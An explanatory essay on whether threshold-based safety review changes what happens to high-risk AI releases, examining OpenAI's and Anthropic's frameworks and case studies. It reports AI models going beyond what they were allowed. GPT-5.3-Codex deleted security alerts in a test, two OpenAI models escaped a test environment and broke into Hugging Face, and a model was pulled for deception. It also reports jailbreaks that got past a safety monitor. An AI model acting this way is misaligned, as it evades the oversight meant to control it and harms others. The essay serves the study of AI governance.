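# Does threshold-based safety review reach high-risk AI releases?

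## What is threshold-based safety review, and when has it reached a release?

Threshold-based safety review means examining an AI system closely only when it meets a stated condition, such as a high score on a test of dangerous abilities. Thorough reviews take scarce expert time, so developers and governments reserve them for the systems that look most dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses typical reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applies the strictest safeguards to models that pose greater risk and allows more flexibility for lower-risk systems.

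It is unclear whether threshold-based review changes what happens to the riskiest systems or mostly affects minor ones. A release is high-risk here if it could plausibly cause severe harm, whether or not any rule labels it so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

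Counting completed reviews cannot settle whether threshold-based review reaches high-risk releases. If a company reports 110 reviews, that figure leaves out any dangerous release the company failed to flag. It also counts a review that ended in a new safeguard the same as one that ended in a filed document, and a routine update the same as a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### The steps of a review

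OpenAI, for example, has a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The trigger for a review under this framework is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI sets these thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

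The next step is screening, a quick first judgement of whether a system has met the trigger. OpenAI screens its own systems (self-classification), asking whether a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Screening covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally. It also covers older models deployed under significantly changed conditions, for example if OpenAI releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Models that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below the threshold ordinarily need no additional measures. Models in scope go through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI chooses in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold.

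Staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert attempts to draw out harmful behaviour or laboratory studies by outsiders. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a report on how severe harm could come about, what protects against each route, how well the protection works and how much risk remains. OpenAI has begun to move from these reports towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

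The group can then recommend deployment, more evidence, stronger safeguards or different launch conditions, and OpenAI asks it to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI publishes its findings with the release, typically in a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

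A gate is a point that a release cannot pass without approval. A parallel review runs beside the release process, and the launch does not technically or formally need its approval. By this definition, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group conducts a parallel review. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, may reject its advice and can decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive's go/no-go decision is a gate, but the chief executive also runs the business. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement was similar. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided, then informed the board and an oversight trust before going ahead.

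OpenAI has since described a process closer to review at each stage. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems) and another before it moves to outside users.

### What can set a review off

Capability triggers track danger most directly, but they depend on tests that are hard to run well. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of it. The thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

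A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A developer can calculate a model's training compute without testing for dangerous abilities, which helps explain why such thresholds appeal to legislators. But training compute can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. Anthropic's 2025 policy tried to combine compute with capability. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's performance on relevant tasks had improved as much as it would have from a fourfold increase in training compute, or when six months of refinements had accumulated. Below both thresholds, Anthropic required no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it.

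Some triggers depend on the size of the developer. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a safety framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A size rule spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it would miss a dangerous model from one of them.

Use-based triggers depend on where a system will be used and what it can access. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could meet this threshold in one office but not in another.

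Whatever triggers a review, much depends on how the developer handles unclear evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026 with Astra, then an upcoming model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level for cybersecurity. Such a rule catches more of the dangerous systems but also causes some false alarms.

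### Levels in two frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. When METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025, all of them described safeguards for deployment. Only nine set capability thresholds and only nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, while Cohere's and NVIDIA's did neither.

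OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic's former AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were sets of safeguards, and capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. The table gives the main requirements in the two companies' 2025 policies.

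| Level | Example of what puts a model there | Main requirements | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls; in most areas, safeguards against misuse | Security during development; misuse safeguards before external deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security | During development, whatever the release plans |
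| Anthropic, ASL-2 | None: the baseline for every model | Training against harmful answers, enforcement of usage rules, security against opportunistic attackers | All models |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction | Defences against persistent misuse; protection of weights from most non-state attackers | Misuse defences before deployment; security before training equally capable models |
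| Anthropic, ASL-4 | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Protection of weights from state-level attackers; other details still to come | Anthropic to specify before training or deploying such a model |

Requirements differ by area as well as by level. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI also wants safeguards for large-scale internal deployment against misalignment, the risk that the model acts against its makers' intentions. For High capability in AI self-improvement, its guidelines list only security controls. A model could therefore cross that threshold and still be released to the public on the terms its makers had already planned.

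No model was classified as Critical until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic moved away from fixed levels when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now uses ASLs only to describe the safeguards on existing models, and it no longer commits to pausing regardless of what competitors do.

### Measuring reach

A review has reached a high-risk release when it changes what happens to that release. Reach, written R, is the share of all high-risk releases for which this is true:

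R = s × t × c

Here s is the chance that screening flags a high-risk release, t is the chance that a flagged high-risk release is reviewed in time to affect the outcome, and c is the chance that a timely review changes the outcome. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so multiplying them is valid even if the three are related. Reach therefore cannot exceed the smallest of the three. If screening flags a fifth of high-risk releases, review can reach at most a fifth of them, even with perfect reviewers.

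Cancellation is the most drastic way a review can change the outcome of a release. OpenAI scrapped the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Delay is a milder change, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of models intended for deployment, and a larger training run still on hold. A developer can also restrict access, for instance to customers whose identity it has verified, or add safeguards such as filters that block answers about weapons.

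The lowest level on the scale is paperwork only, where reviewers write their report and the release goes ahead as planned. This may be common, as OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few safeguards beyond those it has already built for earlier ones. Reach counts every level except this one. R is a coarse measure because it counts a cancelled model and a slightly stricter filter equally, so any figure for reach needs a description of the changes beside it.

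An invented example shows how far reach can diverge from the number of reviews. Developers make 1,000 releases, 20 of them high-risk. Screening flags 12 of the high-risk releases and 98 of the other 980, and reviewers get to every flagged release in time. They change the outcome for 30% of the other flagged releases but only 10% of the flagged high-risk ones, perhaps because those are the flagship products that companies least want to delay.

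| | Releases | Flagged and reviewed | Outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 20 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Other | 980 | 98 | 29.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 30.6 |

Reviewers have completed 110 reviews and changed about 31 releases, more than a quarter of those they examined, but only about one of the 31 was high-risk. With s = 0.6, t = 1 and c = 0.1, reach is 6%.

If screening instead catches 18 of the 20 high-risk releases (s = 0.9) and reviewers change half of those (c = 0.5), reach rises to 45%, or nine of the 20. Most of the gain comes from c, because better screening alone would have raised reach only to 9%, while firmer reviews alone would have raised it to 30%. If nothing changes for the other 980 releases, completed reviews rise from 110 to 116 and changed releases from 31 to about 38. An outsider who saw only those totals could easily miss that reach had grown more than sevenfold.

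Real cases are harder to judge than invented ones because nobody can see what would have happened without the review. A safety finding appears to have stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal business one because the model would not have been good for users. If OpenAI would have shelved a poor product anyway, the safety review did not change the outcome. Similarly, Anthropic reserves the freedom to pause development even when its policy does not require it, so a pause alone would not prove that a threshold had caused it. Crediting every such decision to review would overstate how often review affects releases.

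Anticipation biases the estimate the other way, because developers may make a system safer before a review they expect. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI did so in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology, and it lists stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security controls among the steps it took. A model prepared in this way can pass its review without any changes. A measurement taken at that point would show no effect from the review, even if the developer would not have built the safeguards without expecting one.

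## Why might review weaken as the stakes rise?

In the invented example above, reviewers changed the outcome for a smaller share of the flagged high-risk releases than of the other flagged releases. Sceptics of threshold-based review expect the same in practice. They argue that developers lose the most by delaying important releases and lose little by conceding minor cases, that the developer often decides for itself whether a system has met the trigger, and that powerful people inside the company back the largest launches. If all of this is true, a developer will report and repair its small products but release its riskiest ones as planned.

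The argument also depends on the riskiest releases being the most valuable. This is often true of general-purpose models, because the skills customers pay for are also useful to attackers. A specialised biology model that earned almost nothing but could help someone design a pathogen would be an exception.

### Testing the premises

A developer that delays a model can keep selling its old one, so the cost of delay is the business it loses in the meantime. This cost is highest when rivals are close behind. Anthropic's finances give some idea of how much money could be at stake. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company owes $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about $1.4 billion a week, whether or not its next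 model is ready.

The premise about self-classification is largely accurate for Anthropic. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say, but outsiders can contradict them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, and METR expected it to revise the public version. METR relied partly on non-public material that Anthropic chose to share, so this check depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

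A senior executive who wants a launch can overrule a cautious reviewer, but senior backing can also get busy teams to do safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Making the company's models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) took work from many departments with other priorities. He thinks it happened largely because everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal. Large launches also attract government attention. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public yet, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. A minor product would probably not have drawn that response.

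In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They were easy to admit, but that is not evidence that it hid anything larger. Evidence of avoidance is firmer in merger control, where economists have measured how companies keep deals out of review.

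The sceptics' opponents reply that hiding a problem also becomes riskier for the developer as releases get larger. A dangerous fault in a flagship model would affect more people, so more people could notice it, publicise it and sue. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the developer's losses from admitting a problem grow faster than its expected losses from hiding one.

### A model of the decision to declare

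Suppose a developer knows that its system has crossed a threshold and must decide whether to declare this. Declaring costs C, which covers delay, extra safeguards and lost customers. Staying silent costs nothing unless someone exposes the omission. If the chance of exposure is p and the resulting loss is L, silence has an expected cost of p × L. A purely self-interested developer declares when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

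The table applies this rule to invented figures, with p = 0.15 throughout.

| Release | C | L | C/L | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2 million | $20 million | 0.10 | $3 million | Declare |
| Large | $200 million | $1 billion | 0.20 | $150 million | Stay silent |
| Large, with a heavier loss if exposed | $200 million | $5 billion | 0.04 | $750 million | Declare |

Between the small release and the first large one, the cost of declaring rises a hundredfold while the loss from exposure rises only fiftyfold, so staying silent becomes cheaper. If the loss were $5 billion, the developer would declare again. Higher stakes therefore weaken review only when C grows faster than p × L. The chance of exposure matters as much as the loss. If auditors or whistleblowers raised p to 0.25, the developer would declare the large release even with a loss of $1 billion.

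L is limited because a company cannot lose much more than it is worth. A start-up worth $1 billion could pay for only a small fraction of the losses that OpenAI counts as severe harm, so fear of liability would restrain it less than if it could pay for all of them.

The model leaves out sincere concern for safety. In the table's second row, staying silent saves $50 million, but if the people in charge would give up more than that to avoid the danger, they declare anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed the delay of Claude Mythos Preview among decisions that cost the company a good deal. Amodei also conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them.

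The model also assumes that the developer knows whether its system has crossed the threshold, which is often untrue. Suppose staff see only an even chance that the small release has crossed it, and that exposure would cost nothing if it has not. The expected cost of silence then falls from $3 million to $1.5 million, less than the $2 million cost of declaring. This uncertainty can affect the result even if nobody lies, because people can settle on the convenient reading of ambiguous test results and believe it.

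Finally, a developer with a voluntary policy has an option that the model lacks. It can rewrite the policy so that declaring costs less.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with two lists: measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

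The rewrite also turned Anthropic's duty to secure model weights against theft by states into a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic dropped the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which would have required a case that the risks from misalignment had been reduced to acceptable levels. The company kept the ASL-3 protections already in place.

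Version 3.0 added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. It also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. These reports also cover internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. If Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that rivals' systems already create similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

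Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after hesitantly judging that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of it. The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before that judgement. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for its most capable new models, so it did some of the work that declaring the threshold crossed would have required.

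Karnofsky's case for the rewrite closely matches the sceptical argument. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the highest thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring the public little benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. His testimony is useful because he saw the process from inside and was admitting something awkward about his employer, but it also supports a change he had spent a year promoting.

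Karnofsky adds that evidence of danger rarely arrives all at once. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping novices with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where they cannot show that a model is safe or persuade others that it is dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone during that period would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

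His remedy is to set targets that are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with better resistance to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons, because staff could see how to reach that goal. Protection against state-backed thieves seemed too far off to create similar urgency. The new Roadmap has some early results of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal on testing its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to look for jailbreaks, though Anthropic both set that goal and judged the result.

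One critic commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. The critic also recalled warning them that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and said they dismissed the warning. By this account, Anthropic gained trust from a promise it was never likely to keep. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression of being bound, but points out that the policy always allowed revisions.

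Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first viewed version 3.0 somewhat negatively. Their main worry was that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends the launch would probably provoke less of a reaction. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and noted that Anthropic still mostly assesses itself.

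Williams and Freund became more favourable to Anthropic's policy after comparing the company's realistic options. Pausing would have meant falling behind. Keeping the promise to pause and then using an exception to escape it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk. Openly dropping the promise and adding new reports seemed better to them than either. They valued the information about internal models and the concrete near-term goals, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their approval still depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

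In the declaration model, version 3.0 lowers C. If declaring the large release cost only $100 million, C/L would fall to 0.10 and the developer would declare it. But declaring costs less partly because less has to happen afterwards, which can make review less likely to change the outcome. Suppose a strict policy leads a developer to declare 20% of its high-risk releases and changes the outcome for 90% of those, while a lenient policy leads it to declare 80% and changes the outcome for 20% of those. If every review is timely, reach is 18% under the strict policy and 16% under the lenient one. The public would learn of four times as many high-risk releases under the lenient policy, but review would change the outcome for slightly fewer.

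### Clauses about competitors

Before 2026, frameworks also had clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals did not match them. Karnofsky, who developed the idea of these frameworks with METR in 2023, quotes an early version of such a clause from METR. It set a demanding condition for going ahead. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

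Anthropic widened the exception in its own policy. According to GovAI, the 2023 version reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows changes if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

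The third version of Anthropic's policy reverses the starting point. Previously Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it begins with less demanding ones and promises to strengthen them in certain circumstances. Anthropic commits to delay only for a model that has passed its threshold for automated research, and then only in two situations:

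- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay until it can do so or loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument themselves. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

If a single careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far from the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, so this may well be the usual situation. He defends the cautious wording because a developer cannot easily find out how well its rivals protect their models. He also expects the commitments to do little good or harm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), likewise reads Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company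 will slow down only if the industry does.

Clauses that let a developer relax its rules in response to competition support the sceptics' case better than the premise about powerful sponsors does. Competition is usually strongest over the most capable models, so a developer is most likely to have grounds for relaxing its rules when the stakes are highest.

### Later versions and the declaration of November 2026

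Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, with mixed effects on review. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report, but it also lets the company limit the fully unredacted version to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see it.

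The thresholds also changed. In version 3.0, the higher biological and chemical threshold covered a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause far more damage than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to replace scarce world-leading specialists, which is a harder test, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19.

Anthropic found its threshold for automated research especially difficult to define. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means 81-fold growth, as much as in two normal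 years. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible that AI is responsible for much of it, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress. A constant pace therefore does not meet this second condition, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

These conditions leave much room for judgement, and Anthropic soon had to apply them while preparing to sell shares to the public. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most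 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published that review on 5 November, along with a broader analysis. The analysis found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the analysis that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic had warned only that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amended prospectus declaring that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the same filing it set a price range for an offering of up to $64.4 billion.

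Anthropic's declaration does not fit easily with a simple version of the sceptical argument, because it came at a time of great commercial importance. The declaration model can explain it in several ways. METR's findings had made silence easier to expose, so p was high. Misleading investors in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so L was high too. C was much lower than it would once have been, because the new policy required more security research, monitoring and reporting but no automatic pause. Karnofsky had predicted that companies would be more candid under such a policy. Because all three changed at once, this case cannot show how much the policy rewrite contributed, or whether Anthropic would have declared the threshold anyway.

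The declaration also came too late to affect Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company had released on 9 November. In the accompanying system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. In the filing a day later, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

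## What changed when models crossed their makers' own thresholds?

Anthropic released its newest models a day before declaring that its research threshold had been met. In four earlier cases, the developer acted on a threshold before or at launch, so review could still change the release. All four cases involved prominent products, so they are a reasonable test of the claim that review weakens as the stakes rise.

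In three of the four cases, the developer treated the model as having crossed the threshold only as a precaution, because it could not show that the model fell below it. With Astra, OpenAI began with a precautionary step and later concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

| Model and level | Basis | Known delay | Limits on access at launch | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Could not rule it out | None announced | Filters on weapons-related requests | 22 May 2025 |
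| ChatGPT agent, High (biology) | Precaution without definitive evidence | None announced | Paying subscribers; filters on risky biology | 17 July 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High (cybersecurity) | Could not rule it out | Full access for outside developers' software came later | Identity checks for frequent high-risk use | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical (cybersecurity) | Could not rule it out on 7 August; positive finding on 1 September | Parts of development and release, for several weeks | Advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers | 3 September 2026 |

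### Two biological thresholds in 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that any earlier model crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. In one trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who could consult Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

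Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, models that check prompts and answers in real time and block any that could help someone build such a weapon. The company also offered rewards for finding jailbreaks and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them. But just before the launch, Anthropic had made its security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders.

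OpenAI's first release at the High level for biology was ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards. These included two-stage automated monitoring, which OpenAI later copied for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A fast classifier picks out conversations on the sensitive subject, then a slower reasoning model judges whether each answer is safe to show. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards since June, which may be why it announced no delay.

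OpenAI also scores its tests cautiously. It counts refusals as correct answers, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions can look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra correctly answered 63% of a set of questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90%. Without this rule, better safety training could have put the model below the level at which OpenAI requires the safeguards.

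More than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still described its High designation for biology as precautionary. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. It also said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. A large trial also left it unclear how much Anthropic's models help novices. If either company had waited for proof, it might have released several generations of models without the extra safeguards.

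### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. A model at this level removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI looked for strong results on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks.

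GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles and did slightly better on web applications, at 90% against 87%. It improved most on the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. In one scenario it found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. After OpenAI closed that loophole, the model failed the scenario.

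OpenAI considers passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level, partly because the simulated networks lack the active defences of well-protected real ones. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber abilities, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in its multi-stage attack suite. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out. Altman was less guarded in public, writing that the model was OpenAI's first to hit High for cybersecurity, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*.

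The designation did affect the launch. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately, but Goldman reports that OpenAI held back full access through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model automatically and at scale. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and extended the two-stage monitoring to cybersecurity. It also redirected some suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expected this and the other measures to affect only a very small share of traffic. Logged-in users had the advanced abilities by default, but those who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep them.

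Testers found serious weaknesses in these safeguards before launch. In 1,375 hours of work, mostly with earlier models, they found six universal jailbreaks that got past the reasoning monitor on every request in a set of forbidden requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. It worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI promised to fix the six jailbreaks but judged that they should not block the launch, because attackers would still face its other safeguards.

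The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework lists for large-scale internal use of a High cybersecurity model. Because California law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

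OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

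The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Instead, OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card on launch day. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the original wording ambiguous. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view.

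OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether the framework required more.

OpenAI was also cautious about only one of the two conditions for the safeguards. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, yet it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to apply them even under its own interpretation of the framework.

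No ruling or penalty has become public. California's Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, in a newsletter presenting the Midas Project's findings, points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. The dispute resumed in July, after two later OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder said that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

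### Astra and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's full definition, a model has Critical cybersecurity capability if it can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Some experts told Nolan in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack already seemed to qualify. The Midas Project's founder agreed but admitted that the wording left room for dispute, since it was unclear whether the flaws those models exploited were severe enough. OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models met the standard.

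On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was not involved in the attack. It had reached this view the night before, after several days of test results. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it ran as an agent, including during training and tests.

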